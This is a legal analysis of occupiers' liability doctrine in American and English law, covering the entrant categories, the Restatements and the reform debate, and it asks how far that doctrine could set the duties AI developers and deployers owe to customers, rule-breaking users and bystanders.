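# What care AI companies owe to customers, other users and bystanders: the occupier's duty as a model

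## How an occupier's duty depends on who enters

Tort law lets people who are wrongfully injured claim compensation from whoever is responsible. For well over a century, English and American courts based the care that an occupier of land owed to a visitor on the visitor's status. The occupier owed the most care to customers, less to guests and the least to trespassers. Companies that build and run AI systems also deal with people on very different terms, including paying customers, people who break the service's rules, and people who never used the system but are harmed by it. How far can the land rules guide the care that these companies owe to each group?

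Judges made most of the rules on occupiers' duties, and American states apply different versions. The classic American version dates from 1965. Many states have since merged or dropped the categories of entrant, but courts in Michigan, for example, still apply the 1965 version.

### What a negligence claim requires

Most claims for accidental injury on someone else's land are negligence claims. The claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and harm, the four elements the Michigan Supreme Court listed in *Kandil-Elsayed v F & E Oil, Inc* (2023).

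A duty of care is a legal obligation to take care towards a particular person. Without one, carelessness brings no liability in negligence, however serious it was. Breach is a failure to take the care that the duty requires, usually reasonable care, which is the care a reasonably prudent person would have taken. This standard is objective, so a newly licensed teenager must drive as carefully as anyone else (Choi 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*). Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between them is not too remote or unforeseeable. Harm means an actual injury, typically to body or property, so a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but is not liable in negligence.

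The judge decides whether a duty exists, because that is a question of law, and the jury decides whether the defendant breached it. There are exceptions: a jury may have to settle disputed facts on which the duty depends, and a judge may rule on breach when the evidence leaves nothing to dispute. The division matters because a judge who finds no duty ends the case before any jury considers how careless the defendant was.

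Choi notes that nobody contests duty in most negligence cases. But *Premises Liability*, a 1974 survey in the *Indiana Law Review*, called occupiers' liability the largest area of law in which duty still limited liability for negligence.

The standard wording of the classic land rules comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from section 328E onwards. A Restatement is a systematic statement of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars. It isn't binding until a court adopts it, and state courts adopt some sections and not others.

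### The occupier and the three kinds of entrant

Section 328E defines the "possessor" of land, the American term for the occupier, as the person who occupies the land and intends to control it. A possessor who leaves keeps that status if nobody has taken over. If no one fits either description, the possessor is whoever has the right to occupy the land immediately. The definition depends on control rather than ownership, so a farmer who rents a field from its owner is its occupier.

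The Supreme Court of Missouri set out the categories of entrant in *Carter v. Kinney* (1995). Everyone who enters is a trespasser until the occupier gives permission, which makes them a licensee. A licensee becomes an invitee only when the occupier has an interest in the visit that gives the visitor reason to believe the premises are safe.

Under § 329, a **trespasser** is someone who enters or stays on land without the occupier's consent or any other legal right. Bad intent isn't required, so the term covers a driver who mistakes a private road for a public one as well as a burglar.

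A **licensee**, under § 330, may enter or stay only because the occupier consents. This category includes dinner guests, even though the host has invited them in the ordinary sense of the word. Jonathan Carter, the claimant in the Missouri case, went to an early-morning Bible study at Ronald and Mary Kinney's home, slipped on ice in the driveway and broke his leg. He had signed up for the class and the Kinneys were expecting people, but the court held that he was a licensee because the Kinneys gained nothing material from his visit and had opened their home to members of one church rather than to the public.

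Under § 332, an **invitee** is either a business visitor or a public invitee. A business visitor comes for a purpose connected, directly or indirectly, with business dealings with the occupier. A public invitee comes as a member of the public, for a purpose for which the occupier holds the land open. The business connection can be quite loose. In *Sims v. Giles* (2001), the South Carolina Court of Appeals held that an electricity meter reader was an invitee of the householder whose gate fell on her, because her visit served the contract for his electricity supply. The trial judge had classed her as a licensee and rejected her claim on that ground.

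Courts disagree about why an occupier owes an invitee more care, and their answer decides some cases. On one view, the occupier owes extra care in return for the prospect of profit. On the other, an occupier who opens a place to visitors implies that it is fit for them, whether or not the occupier expects to make money. Driscoll (2006) recounts in *The Law of Premises Liability in America* that William Prosser, a leading American torts scholar, argued in 1942 that this implied assurance was the original basis for the duty.

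Violet Moeller's claim depended on which of the two views the court took. She tripped over a concrete tire stop in a church car park on her way to Bible study and broke her arm. In *Stitt v Holland Abundant Life Fellowship* (2000), the Michigan Supreme Court acknowledged that most courts to consider the point had accepted the public invitee. It refused to follow them, called the prospect of gain "a sort of quid pro quo" for the higher duty, and held that she was a licensee. Her past donations to the church would not have changed her status.

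### What the occupier owes to each

An occupier owes an invitee reasonable care to make the premises safe. Section 343 covers dangerous conditions that the occupier knows about or would discover by taking reasonable care, so the occupier has to inspect the premises. The section applies only if the occupier also has reason to realise that the risk is unreasonable and to expect that invitees will miss the danger or fail to protect themselves. The occupier must then repair the condition or warn invitees about it, depending on the circumstances. An invitee who falls despite reasonable precautions has no claim.

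Under § 343A, an occupier is generally not liable for obvious dangers unless it should anticipate that they will hurt someone anyway. Ahlam Kandil-Elsayed believed there was ice under the snow on a petrol station forecourt, but she crossed it to pay for her fuel and fell. Michigan's lower courts dismissed her claim, holding that the station owed her no duty because the danger was obvious. The state's supreme court reversed their decisions. It held that obviousness bears on whether the station breached its duty and on how far her own fault should reduce her damages, and it left both issues to a jury.

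The occupier owes a licensee less. Under § 342 the occupier must make a dangerous condition safe or warn of it, but only if the occupier knows or has reason to know of the condition and the licensee does not know of it. The occupier has no duty to inspect. A warning gives the guest what the Restatement's commentary, quoted by Driscoll, calls "an opportunity for an intelligent choice" about whether the visit is worth the risk. Prosser's justification was that a guest joins the household for the evening and takes the house as the family takes it. The Kinneys won under this rule because Mr Kinney had shovelled the drive the night before and did not know that ice had formed since.

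"Reason to know" is ambiguous. In *State v. Tennison*, a 1974 Texas case, Justice Reavley read § 342 to mean that an occupier who knows facts that would alert a reasonable person to the danger counts as knowing of the danger. But he wrote this in a concurrence, and Texas courts continued to require actual knowledge. The § 342 duty covers only the condition of the land. An occupier who is doing something on the land, such as driving a tractor, must take reasonable care not to injure a licensee.

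Under § 333, an occupier generally owes a trespasser no duty of reasonable care. The occupier must still refrain from wilful or wanton injury, so setting a trap for intruders leads almost automatically to liability. The sections after § 333 make exceptions. Driscoll notes that most of these concern people who trespass constantly, a particular trespasser whose presence the occupier knows of or has reason to know of, or children, who have a special rule.

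The exception for constant trespassers is narrower than it sounds, as the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Humphrey v. Glenn* (2005) illustrates. Eric Humphrey was riding a four-wheeler in search of a short cut to a petrol station. He turned into a farm road that he took for a public one and drove into a wire cable stretched across it at about head height. The Glenns, who leased the farm, had put the cable there to keep trucks off their fields. They knew that people on four-wheelers still came, that trespassers tore down the warning signs, and that the bare cable was hard to see. The court accepted that § 335 could make them liable, but only if several things were true together:

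- trespassers constantly intruded on that limited area, and the Glenns knew or should have known it;
- the Glenns had created or maintained the danger, and knew that it was likely to kill or seriously injure someone;
- they had reason to believe that trespassers would not discover it;
- they had failed to take reasonable care to warn.

Even then, they were not obliged to take the cable down. The jury had put the damages at $100,000 and split the fault equally. The court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told the jurors to ask whether trespassers came "frequently", while the section requires "constantly".

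Sections 336 and 337 cover known trespassers. Once the occupier knows that someone is there, they must use reasonable care in carrying on activities and in warning of highly dangerous artificial conditions. A New Mexico jury instruction, *Duty to trespasser; activity of owner*, from NMOneSource, covers both constant and known trespassers. It requires ordinary care in activities that carry an unreasonable risk of death or great bodily harm, if the owner knows or should know of either kind of trespasser and has reason to believe that the trespassers will not realise the risk.

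### One rotten stair, three injured people

Suppose a shopkeeper lives above her shop. A wooden staircase leads from the ground floor to a second sales floor and then up to her flat. One step has rotted underneath, and paint hides the rot. A shopper puts a foot through the step and breaks a leg. The same accident could happen to a dinner guest or a burglar.

In the first case, the shopkeeper knew about the rot and did nothing. The shopper has a good claim under § 343, because the danger was known, hidden and easy to guard against. The guest also has a good claim, under § 342, though a warning such as "Mind the fourth step" would probably have defeated it. The burglar has no claim, even though the shopkeeper knew about the step, because she did not know he was there. If she had heard him break in and seen him heading for the stairs, and had known that the fall could kill him, § 337 might have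 required her to shout a warning.

Now suppose that the shopkeeper didn't know the step was rotten, but a reasonable inspection would have revealed it. The shopper still wins, because a shopkeeper has to inspect the parts of the building that she opens to customers. The guest now loses, because the shopkeeper had no duty to inspect on the guest's behalf, and the burglar loses as before. Only the guest's claim depends on what the shopkeeper actually knew. The guest could still win if the step had been sagging for weeks and the shopkeeper had felt it give, because on Justice Reavley's reading of § 342, those facts would count as knowledge of the danger.

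A real dispute of this kind arose in Houston. Maribel Ruvalcaba took her two-year-old son Johnathan to an office building to meet his father for lunch. On the way out, the boy fell through an open staircase banister and landed on his head. A trial judge found the building's owner negligent and awarded the family about $8.4 million. In *American Industries Life Insurance Co. v. Ruvalcaba* (2001), the Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals reversed the judgment and awarded the family nothing.

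The father worked for a company with offices in the building, not for the owner, and the court found no evidence that the owner had invited the mother and child or stood to gain from their visit. Johnathan was therefore at best a licensee, and the owner had to have actual knowledge of the danger. The family's expert called the staircase a flagrant breach of the building code that an inspection would have revealed. But nobody had inspected it. The manager had used those stairs for ten years and kept the code in his office, and the court held that even this did not prove that he knew they were dangerous. (The family did not rely on the special rule for children.)

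That result is uncomfortable because an owner who never inspects is better protected from a licensee's claim than one who inspects, finds the defect and delays the repair. The duty to inspect removes that advantage, but owners owe it only to invitees.

### How status changes during a visit

An entrant's status depends on where the person is and why, so it can change within minutes. Under the Restatement's commentary, a visitor has an invitee's protection only on the part of the land that the invitation covers, and only for a reasonable time to do what they came to do. A customer who enters the shopkeeper's private rooms becomes a trespasser if they have no permission, or a licensee if they have permission to use the bathroom there.

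The Court of Appeals of Kentucky's *Whelan v. Van Natta* (1964) shows that a visitor's status can change during a single visit. Thomas Whelan bought cigarettes at a grocery, then asked the owner for a box for his son. The owner told him to find one in the back room. The room was dark, and Whelan fell down an open stairwell as he walked towards a window. The court ruled against him, holding that he had been an invitee at the counter but was a licensee in the storeroom.

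The decision looks harsh even under § 342, which obliges an occupier to warn a licensee of known hidden dangers. The grocer presumably knew about his own stairwell, and he admitted giving no warning. The judges also blamed Whelan for walking into the dark without looking for a light. Under the law of that period, a claimant's own carelessness could defeat the whole claim, so Whelan might have lost even without the change of status.

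### Why the occupier's freedom came first

The usual explanation for these gradations is that English and American law valued landowners' freedom. *Premises Liability* quotes a traditional formula that made the owner "sovereign within his own boundaries". When the general law of negligence began to require reasonable care of everyone in the nineteenth century, judges adapted it to that older idea. Owners could leave a private yard in whatever condition they liked, because strangers had no business there, but someone who opened a shop expected strangers all day and had given up part of that freedom.

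Judges' distrust of juries also played a part. Jurors were more likely to be visitors to other people's property than landowners, and the survey quotes a 1953 article by Marsh arguing that judges were unwilling to leave landowners to a jury's verdict. Fixed categories let the judge keep control. In a British case of 1929, Viscount Dunedin described the line between the categories as "absolutely rigid", with nothing in between.

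Later critics, including the US Supreme Court, traced the scheme to feudalism. Driscoll, who defends the scheme, finds that odd as an account of its American history. Writers usually date its arrival in the United States to a Massachusetts decision of 1865, when the state was industrialising and had few feudal features.

The rule on trespassers has two competing justifications. One is that trespassers are wrongdoers who must accept the premises as they find them. The other, which the Supreme Court of Missouri adopted in Humphrey's case, is that an occupier cannot guard against people whose arrival is unforeseeable. Most states that have faced the question make exceptions for places where people constantly trespass and for trespassers the occupier knows about. Foreseeability explains both exceptions, but if the rule rests on wrongdoing, it is hard to see why a trespasser should gain protection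 because many others trespass in the same place.

### The people around an AI system

In the AI industry, a *developer* trains an AI model, and a *deployer* puts an AI system into use or offers it to others. One company is often both, but a bank that builds a help desk on another company's model is only a deployer. *Customers* pay for a service, while other people use one for free. A *downstream user* reaches the model through someone else's product, as the bank's account holders do. An *adversarial user* deliberately bypasses safeguards or uses the service in ways that its operator forbids. A *bystander* is harmed by the system, or by someone using it, without being a user. That harm may come from an *AI agent*, a system that takes actions such as running code or making purchases with little step-by-step direction. Choi expects disputes about both adversarial users and bystanders. Developers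 may argue that they could not foresee malicious prompts, though courts have sometimes treated hijackers as foreseeable. Some courts may also accept that the developer of a free service owes no duty to distant victims it could not foresee at release.

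## The dispute over replacing the categories with one standard

### England changes the law twice

England, where the categories began, was the first country to abandon them. The House of Lords, then its highest court, had endorsed the old rules and in the 1950s could not yet depart from its own decisions. Bailey (2012) explains in *Occupiers' Liability* that the change therefore had to come from Parliament.

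Parliament dealt with lawful visitors first. Under section 2 of the *Occupiers' Liability Act 1957*, an occupier owes the same "common duty of care" to all of them, whether dinner guests or shoppers. The occupier must take reasonable care to keep visitors reasonably safe while they use the premises for the purpose that the invitation or permission covers, but may limit or exclude the duty by agreement where the law allows. Courts still consider differences between visitors when deciding what was reasonable. An occupier must expect children to be less careful than adults, but may expect an electrician to guard against the ordinary risks of electrical work. A warning protects the occupier only if it was enough to make the visitor reasonably safe, whereas under the American § 342 a warning to a guest is normally enough.

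The 1957 Act left trespassers under the rule in *Addie v Dumbreck*, the 1929 decision in which Viscount Dunedin called the lines between categories rigid. A colliery company's machinery had caught a boy in a field that the company knew local people used as a playground. The House of Lords held that the company was not liable, because an occupier's only duty to trespassers was to avoid acting recklessly towards those it knew were there.

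The House reconsidered that rule in *British Railways Board v. Herrington* (1972), having given itself the power to do so in 1966. In June 1965 a six-year-old boy was playing with other children on public land at Mitcham, beside an electrified railway. The fence was in very bad repair, and a well-trodden track led to a gap in it. The boy got through, touched the live rail and was severely injured. The railway had received a report of children on the line a few weeks earlier, but nobody knew that this boy was there, so under *Addie* he had no claim.

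Lord Reid, one of the five judges who heard the case in the House of Lords, thought that occupiers owed trespassers more than *Addie* required but less than reasonable care. He reasoned that drivers choose to put other people at risk and so must meet an objective standard, whereas trespassers force the relationship on the occupier by coming in. He therefore asked only what a conscientious and humane person with this occupier's knowledge, skill and resources would have done. He wrote that trespassers "must take the occupier as they find him". A poor occupier might escape liability for omitting a precaution that a large organisation would have to take. The Railways Board, a large organisation that could easily have inspected and mended its fence, lost the case.

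Scotland had already gone further with a 1960 statute that required occupiers to take reasonable care towards everyone who entered, including trespassers. Lord Reid declined to copy it because English judges, unlike Scottish juries, had to give reasons that the losing side could appeal, and he foresaw a long period of uncertainty while the courts worked out on appeal what was reasonable. *Herrington* produced uncertainty anyway, because the five judges defined the new duty in different ways. According to *Judges, child trespassers and occupiers' liability*, concern about this led to a referral to the Law Commission, the official law reform body, in 1976.

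The result was the *Occupiers' Liability Act 1984*, which sets three conditions for a duty to anyone who is not a lawful visitor. The occupier must know of the danger or have reasonable grounds to believe that it exists. The occupier must also know, or have reasonable grounds to believe, that the person is near the danger or may come near it. Finally, it must be reasonable to expect the occupier to offer some protection against the risk. If all three are met, as they surely were at Mitcham, the occupier must take reasonable care to prevent injury, and a warning or a deterrent may be enough. The duty doesn't cover damage to the trespasser's property. Bailey, writing almost thirty years later, found that both Acts seemed to have worked well and that there was no pressure to change them.

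### A cracked tap in California

In the United States, judges made the reform, starting with the US Supreme Court in 1959. The case concerned Joseph Kermarec, who had fallen on a staircase while leaving a ship in New York after visiting a crew member. The Court refused to bring the categories into maritime law, calling them a "semantic morass", and held that shipowners owe reasonable care to everyone lawfully aboard.

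State courts had more at stake, because the categories were their own law. The California Supreme Court's decision in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) divided them. In November 1963 Nancy Christian told her landlord that the handle of the cold tap in her bathroom had cracked. A few weeks later, by his account, her guest James Rowland told her he was going to use the bathroom. She didn't mention the tap. The porcelain handle broke in his hand and severed tendons and a nerve. The judge ruled for her without a trial.

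Driscoll points out that Rowland would probably have won under the ordinary American rules, since § 342 obliges a host to warn a guest of a known hidden danger. California's rule was harsher: a guest had to take the premises as they were and could recover only for wilful or wanton injury, unless an exception applied. The exceptions had become strained. One covered "active operations" on the land. After a youth drowned at a party, a court used it to reason that the hosts might be liable for how they ran the party, though not for the dangerous pool. Another covered "traps", a word that judges could not define consistently. Justice Peters, writing for the majority, argued that the original rules were all too easy to apply, and that the confusion came from judges trying to reach just results while keeping the old terms.

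He began from section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which since 1872 had made everyone responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. Any exception needed clear support in public policy. To decide whether there was such support, a court should weigh several considerations, of which he listed the major ones:

- how foreseeable the harm to the claimant was;
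- how certain it is that the claimant suffered injury;
- how close the connection is between the defendant's conduct and the injury;
- how much moral blame the conduct deserves;
- the policy of preventing future harm;
- the burden on the defendant, and the consequences for the community, of a duty of care with liability for breaching it;
- the availability, cost and prevalence of insurance for the risk.

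Comparing the categories with the list, Peters found that moral blame, the closeness of the connection, the prevention of future harm and the availability of insurance had little or nothing to do with whether the injured person was a customer, a guest or an intruder. Foreseeability usually does depend on that status, because people expect customers more than intruders, but in a particular case the opposite may be true. The burden on the occupier is often the same for everyone, since a repair that protects customers protects the others too. So the court dropped the categories and asked whether the occupier had managed the property reasonably, given the probability of injury to others. A person's life or limb, Peters wrote, "does not become less worthy of protection" because they came without permission or without a business purpose. The entrant's status might still have "some bearing" on liability,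 but it would no longer determine it.

Two of the seven judges dissented. Justice Burke thought the categories gave the law stability, and that a host should not have to "hover over his guests" with warnings about waxed floors and stray toys. He argued that if the law needed such a sweeping change, the legislature should make it.

Rowland was a guest, and Christian knew about the tap. The court could have decided in his favour by adopting § 342, and the facts didn't require it to address trespassers. Most other states later refused to follow the court on trespassers.

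### How far other states went

Courts in Hawaii, Colorado, Rhode Island, New York, New Hampshire, Louisiana and Alaska had abandoned all three categories by 1977. Others, beginning with Minnesota in 1972, merged invitees and licensees but kept a separate rule for trespassers.

The Nebraska Supreme Court's *Heins v. Webster County* (1996) shows why merging the categories appealed to judges. Roger Heins visited a county hospital where his daughter was director of nursing. He said he had also come to arrange to play Santa Claus for the staff. He fell on the landing outside the main entrance, and he and another daughter said they then saw ice there. The trial judge found that he had come to see his daughter, classed him as a licensee and rejected his claim. He could have been an invitee if he had come to see a patient or buy a soft drink from a machine. The Supreme Court saw no extra burden in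 protecting him, because the hospital already owed reasonable care to invitees who used the same door.

The court replaced the two categories with a duty of reasonable care to all lawful visitors. It told judges and juries to consider why, when and how the person entered, how foreseeable the harm was, how the premises were used, how easily the occupier could have repaired the danger or warned of it, and how burdensome protection would have been. It kept the old rule for trespassers, explaining briefly that an occupier should not owe reasonable care to people who are not lawfully there. Woodward, in *Owners and Occupiers of Land Now Owe Those Lawfully on Their Premises*, called the decision a step in the right direction but argued that the court should have dropped the trespasser category as well. The dissenting judges thought the court had already gone too far. They cited a man who fell while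 playing basketball on a YMCA's outdoor court without being a member, and objected that uninvited users like him would now be owed the same care as paying members.

North Carolina did the same in *Nelson v. Freeland* (1998). According to Petersen, in *Nelson v. Freeland*, John Nelson went to Dean Freeland's house to drive him to a business meeting and tripped over a stick on the porch. Nelson was both a friend and a colleague on a business errand, so he might have counted as either a licensee or an invitee. The court merged the two categories. The West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals also merged them, and kept its rule that occupiers need only avoid wilfully or wantonly injuring trespassers.

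In 1996, the Nebraska judges surveyed court decisions and statutes in the fifty states and the District of Columbia. They found that thirty-seven of these jurisdictions had reconsidered the categories. Of those, twenty-three had abolished some or all of them and fourteen had kept them. The remaining fourteen jurisdictions had gone on applying the categories without discussing whether they should.

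A later count comes from a table compiled for a 2008 draft of the Third Restatement, which grouped the states by the standard each applied. *The Status of Trespassers on Land* (Henderson 2009) counts eight states in the table with a single standard for everyone: California, Alaska, Hawaii, Louisiana, Montana, Nevada, New Hampshire and New York. Sixteen states and the District of Columbia had one standard for lawful visitors and another for trespassers, and New Jersey had a hybrid. That leaves twenty-five states with all three categories. *Breaking the Law and Getting Paid for It*, a 2009 comment in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, gives twenty-six from the same table, probably because it includes New Jersey. Both counts are old, and Iowa changed its standard in 2009.

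By then, some of the states that had adopted the single standard early had restored categories. Colorado's legislature did so in 1986, but the state's supreme court struck the statute down because it gave licensees more protection than invitees, and the legislature had to correct the ranking. Rhode Island's supreme court restored the trespasser rule in 1994, when two trespassing motorcyclists who had collided with each other sued the landowner. Even California's legislature protected owners from claims by people injured during or after committing certain felonies on their land. The Iowa Supreme Court observed in 2002 that only one court had abandoned the trespasser rule in twenty-seven years.

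### What the categories protect and what they miss

The most common reason courts gave for keeping the categories was predictability. An occupier who knows the rules can plan precautions and buy insurance, while "reasonable care in all the circumstances" may mean little until a jury decides the case. But the categories were predictable only while judges applied them strictly, and judges often refused to. English judges avoided the harshness of the trespasser rule by pretending that an occupier who tolerated intruders had given them permission, a kind of licence Lord Reid called "purely fictitious". The line between guests and customers has also led to disputes, such as those over Bible students and a meter reader described earlier. It is usually easier to tell who is a trespasser, which helps explain why so many courts kept that category but dropped the distinction between guests and customers.

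A second reason for keeping the categories was to control juries. In 1978 the Supreme Court of Kansas warned that a single standard would leave juries with unbridled discretion, although it merged invitees and licensees in 1994. Nebraska's judges replied that juries already applied reasonable care to invitees and in almost every other kind of tort case. Another concern is cost. Christie (2011), in *A Comment on Restatement Third of Torts' Proposed Treatment of the Liability*, notes that even if the same people won and lost under a single standard, occupiers would pay more because judges could dismiss fewer claims early and more would go to trial. *Breaking the Law and Getting Paid for It* answers with the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating's argument that when people reasonably disagree about whether someone was careful enough, it is fairer for a group of citizens to decide after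 hearing the evidence than for one judge to decide before it.

Driscoll defends the categories on the basis of consent. He reads John Locke and the American founders as holding that secure control of land encourages people to make it productive, which benefits everyone. An occupier takes on duties to others by letting them in. In the 1865 Massachusetts case that brought the categories to America, a railway company had laid planks across its tracks and posted a flagman, who waved a man's wagon across in front of a train. The company was liable because it had invited the public to cross there. It would have owed nothing to someone who crossed where it had offered no invitation.

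Bailey adds an argument that does not depend on any special regard for land. Occupiers' liability often arises from a failure to act, such as not mending a fence, and common-law courts have always been cautious about requiring people to act for the benefit of others. The reason for caution is stronger when the other person came uninvited.

Esper and Keating object that no rational person values money above their own life, so the law should not put an owner's money above someone else's life. Stated this broadly, their argument would rule out every limit on liability for physical injury. The argument from consent supports a special rule for trespassers, but it gives little support for distinguishing guests from customers, because the occupier has admitted both.

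The economic objection applies to all the categories. A negligence rule encourages an occupier to spend on safety up to roughly the cost of the accidents it would prevent. According to a treatise that Driscoll quotes, an occupier under the status rules may save money by letting an accident happen, even when preventing it would have cost less than the accident. The owner of the uninspected Houston staircase is an example.

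### The Third Restatement and the "flagrant" trespasser

Two sections of the Third Restatement were meant to end the dispute. Under § 51 an occupier owes reasonable care to everyone who enters, except the "flagrant trespassers" covered by § 52. The occupier must not injure flagrant trespassers intentionally, wilfully or wantonly, and owes them reasonable care only if they appear to be in danger and unable to protect themselves. The Restatement does not define "flagrant", but its commentary describes a trespass so contrary to the occupier's right to exclusive use of the land that it would be unfair to make the occupier pay for ordinary carelessness. A person who enters to harm the occupier is a flagrant trespasser, but one who walks onto empty land to admire the view is not. Each state would decide where to draw the line between them, by a fixed rule or case by case.

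Iowa adopted § 51 in *Ludman v. Davenport Assumption High School* (2017). A foul ball fractured the skull of a high-school baseball player who was standing in an unprotected part of the visitors' dugout, and a jury found the host school negligent. The school argued that it owed him no duty because the danger of foul balls is obvious to anyone who plays. As the American Law Institute's *The Institute in the Courts* (2017) reports, the Iowa Supreme Court held that an obvious risk did not relieve the school of its duty under § 51.

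However, the court set aside the player's verdict and ordered a new trial, according to Justia's *Ludman v. Davenport Assumption High School* (2017), because the trial judge had excluded the school's evidence of custom and had failed to instruct the jury about the player's own failure to keep a lookout. Both errors concern how careful the two sides had been, which is the question § 51 emphasizes. The player was in the dugout with permission, so the case did not test the rule on trespassers.

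Henderson had attacked *Rowland* in the 1970s, and he attacked § 52 on much the same ground. He objected that the California court had abolished the categories but let judges and juries go on considering status, without telling them how. He would not have made this objection if the court had simply held that occupiers owe everyone reasonable care. In his view, the decision gave trial courts a "roving commission" to favour or disfavour trespassers as they pleased, and the word "flagrant" would give them the same freedom. He argued that everyone who knowingly enters without permission or some other legal right equally disregards the occupier's right to keep them out. A burglar differs from a walker in why they came, so the drafters were really asking who deserves protection. He would have preferred an honest word such as "undeserving", with clearer rules for applying it. He also wondered how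 courts would treat a burglar who changes his mind and is hurt on the way out.

Christie raised a different problem with § 52, which is that a trespasser might lose the owner's protection and later regain it as his visits become more frequent. His example was a commuter who runs across someone's garden every morning, although the owner has told him to stop. The regularity of his visits can help him under the older rules, because it makes him easier to foresee, but it can count against him under § 52, because repeated defiance looks flagrant. The owner must still avoid wanton injury, however, which many courts equate with recklessness, and it may be reckless to leave a hidden danger where someone passes every day. Christie also asked whether an owner could turn every trespasser into a flagrant one by putting up a dramatic enough sign. He argued that a Restatement that invites each state to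 decide what "flagrant" means gives up the uniformity that Restatements exist to promote.

The drafters had anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that some states would want firm rules that are easy to apply and others would want the jury to consider everything, so they left the choice open. *Breaking the Law and Getting Paid for It* offers a fuller defence. States with a single standard had reduced the duty owed to criminals and to people who came for recreation, while states with a separate trespasser rule had added exceptions for children, frequent trespassers and people fleeing danger. The two groups were converging, and the comment places § 52 roughly where they would meet. That is a good reason to expect § 52 to change few results, but it still leaves trial judges without the explanation of "flagrant" that both professors had asked for.

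### The legislatures respond

Opponents of the Third Restatement turned to state legislatures without waiting for courts to adopt it. In September 2010 the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together conservative state legislators and businesses to draft model laws, approved its model *Trespasser Responsibility Act*. The bill's published summary describes it as a response to "reformist" efforts to impose one standard for all entrants. The bill's first rule is that an occupier owes a trespasser no duty of care, with exceptions for intentional injury and for children hurt by highly dangerous artificial conditions. Exceptions for constant and known trespassers, which largely follow the Second Restatement, appear in square brackets, so a legislature can leave them out. ALEC approved the bill again in December 2023.

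In 2011, Texas, North Carolina and Wisconsin each enacted a version of a statute preserving the trespasser rule. North Carolina's courts had already kept the rule in *Nelson*, and the statute made it harder for them to abandon it later.

### Status as a gate or as a factor

The underlying disagreement is over how to use an entrant's status. Courts can use it to decide whether the occupier owes any duty of reasonable care at all, or juries can weigh it as one of the facts in deciding whether the occupier was careful enough.

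Suppose again that the burglar is hurt on the shopkeeper's rotten stair, and that she knew about the step but not about him. Under the Second Restatement, the judge dismisses the claim because of the burglar's status, without asking why she left the step unrepaired. Under *Rowland*, leaving aside any special statute about criminals, his status is one factor, and the court considers the step before deciding, though he may well still lose. Her lawyer can argue that nobody expects a burglar at two in the morning, and his lawyer can reply that she should have mended the step for her customers anyway.

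Sugarman (2024) argues in *Misusing the 'No Duty' Doctrine in Torts Decisions* that courts should speak of "no duty" only where the defendant would escape liability even if its conduct had been unreasonable. If a judge means that nobody could have foreseen the accident, or that the precautions were adequate, the defendant wins because there was no breach, and a jury should normally make that finding. On this view, much "no duty" reasoning, in land cases and elsewhere, takes decisions from juries by using the wrong label.

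Most of the reforms combine a threshold test with a general standard of care. In North Carolina the jury first decides whether the claimant was a lawful visitor, and a pattern instruction in the UNC School of Government's *Status of Party* places the burden of proof on the claimant. Lawful visitors are all owed the same duty, whether they are guests or customers. The English Act of 1984 also sets a threshold for trespassers, but it depends on the occupier's knowledge and the nature of the risk. Iowa adopted a single standard but kept some threshold rules unrelated to the visitor's status. Smith (2023), in the *Iowa Law Review*, describes one of them, the continuing storm doctrine, under which an owner need not clear snow or ice until the storm has ended, so a guest who slips before then has no claim.

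The choice between categories and a single standard would affect whether a court examines an AI company's safeguards. If bypassing them put a user in a category owed less care, a judce could dismiss the user's claim without considering how good the safeguards were. If bypassing them were only one factor under a single standard, the company would have to defend its safeguards, and could cite the user's efforts to defeat them.

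## Whether an AI service resembles premises

The case for borrowing the land rules has four steps:

1. An occupier owes duties to entrants because the occupier controls the place and knows its dangers better than they do.
2. A company that deploys an AI system controls its service and knows the dangers better than users do.
3. Users, like entrants, differ in what the company has permitted them to do and in why they have come.
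4. The care that the company owes may therefore depend on the user's category, as an occupier's does.

Applying the occupier's duty to AI services is a proposal, not existing law. Choi mentions landowners and trespassers only as an example of a rule under which nobody owes a duty. Courts have been deciding claims about AI output under more familiar legal doctrines. A Georgia court, for instance, applied traditional defamation law when it ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

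### Control and the landowner's freedom

Control and knowledge explain why occupiers owe duties at all. A shopkeeper can inspect her stairs and close them, and a shopper can do neither. But control and knowledge don't explain why the duty varies with the entrant. The shopkeeper has the same control over the stairs, and knows just as much about them, whether a shopper or a burglar uses them.

The variation came largely from the older idea that owners may keep their land as they like until they let someone in. That idea is hard to apply to an AI company. A house is useful to its occupant even if nobody visits, but a public chatbot has no purpose without users. A duty to make the chatbot safe also does not intrude on anyone's home life.

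A company might claim a different freedom, to offer new and useful services without crippling liability. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) counts something like this in favour of negligence over stricter forms of liability, because negligence law is more sensitive to the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. Those benefits affect how much care is reasonable, but they are the same whether the injured person was a subscriber or someone who had broken the rules, so they aren't a reason to grade the duty according to who was injured.

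### Hosted services and published models

A company that hosts a model has more control than most occupiers. Every request passes through computers it runs or rents, so it can block some requests, replace the model for everyone overnight and close an account. It can also record whole conversations with customers, as few shopkeepers could. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, saying she was in danger from a former boyfriend who would use ChatGPT to plan violence. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI said it had suspended his account on 8 April, when it first heard of the situation. Her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. The judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs. The two sides disagreed about when OpenAI should have shut him out, but neither doubted that it could, or that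 it had a record of what he had typed.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of this control. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. The developer can't see what these users ask the model, cut off their access or recall their copies, and releasing a corrected version doesn't change copies already in use. Like a landlord who has handed over the keys, the developer is no longer the occupier, and if anyone is, it is whoever runs the copy.

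The developer is still responsible for the care it took beforehand, in training, testing and deciding whether to publish, but that looks more like a manufacturer's responsibility than an occupier's. Choi adds that a developer has a stronger argument that harm was unforeseeable if someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently. He also doubts whether "product" is the right word for a system that teams of people continually manage and service. Hosted systems fit that description, and the comparison with premises works best for them.

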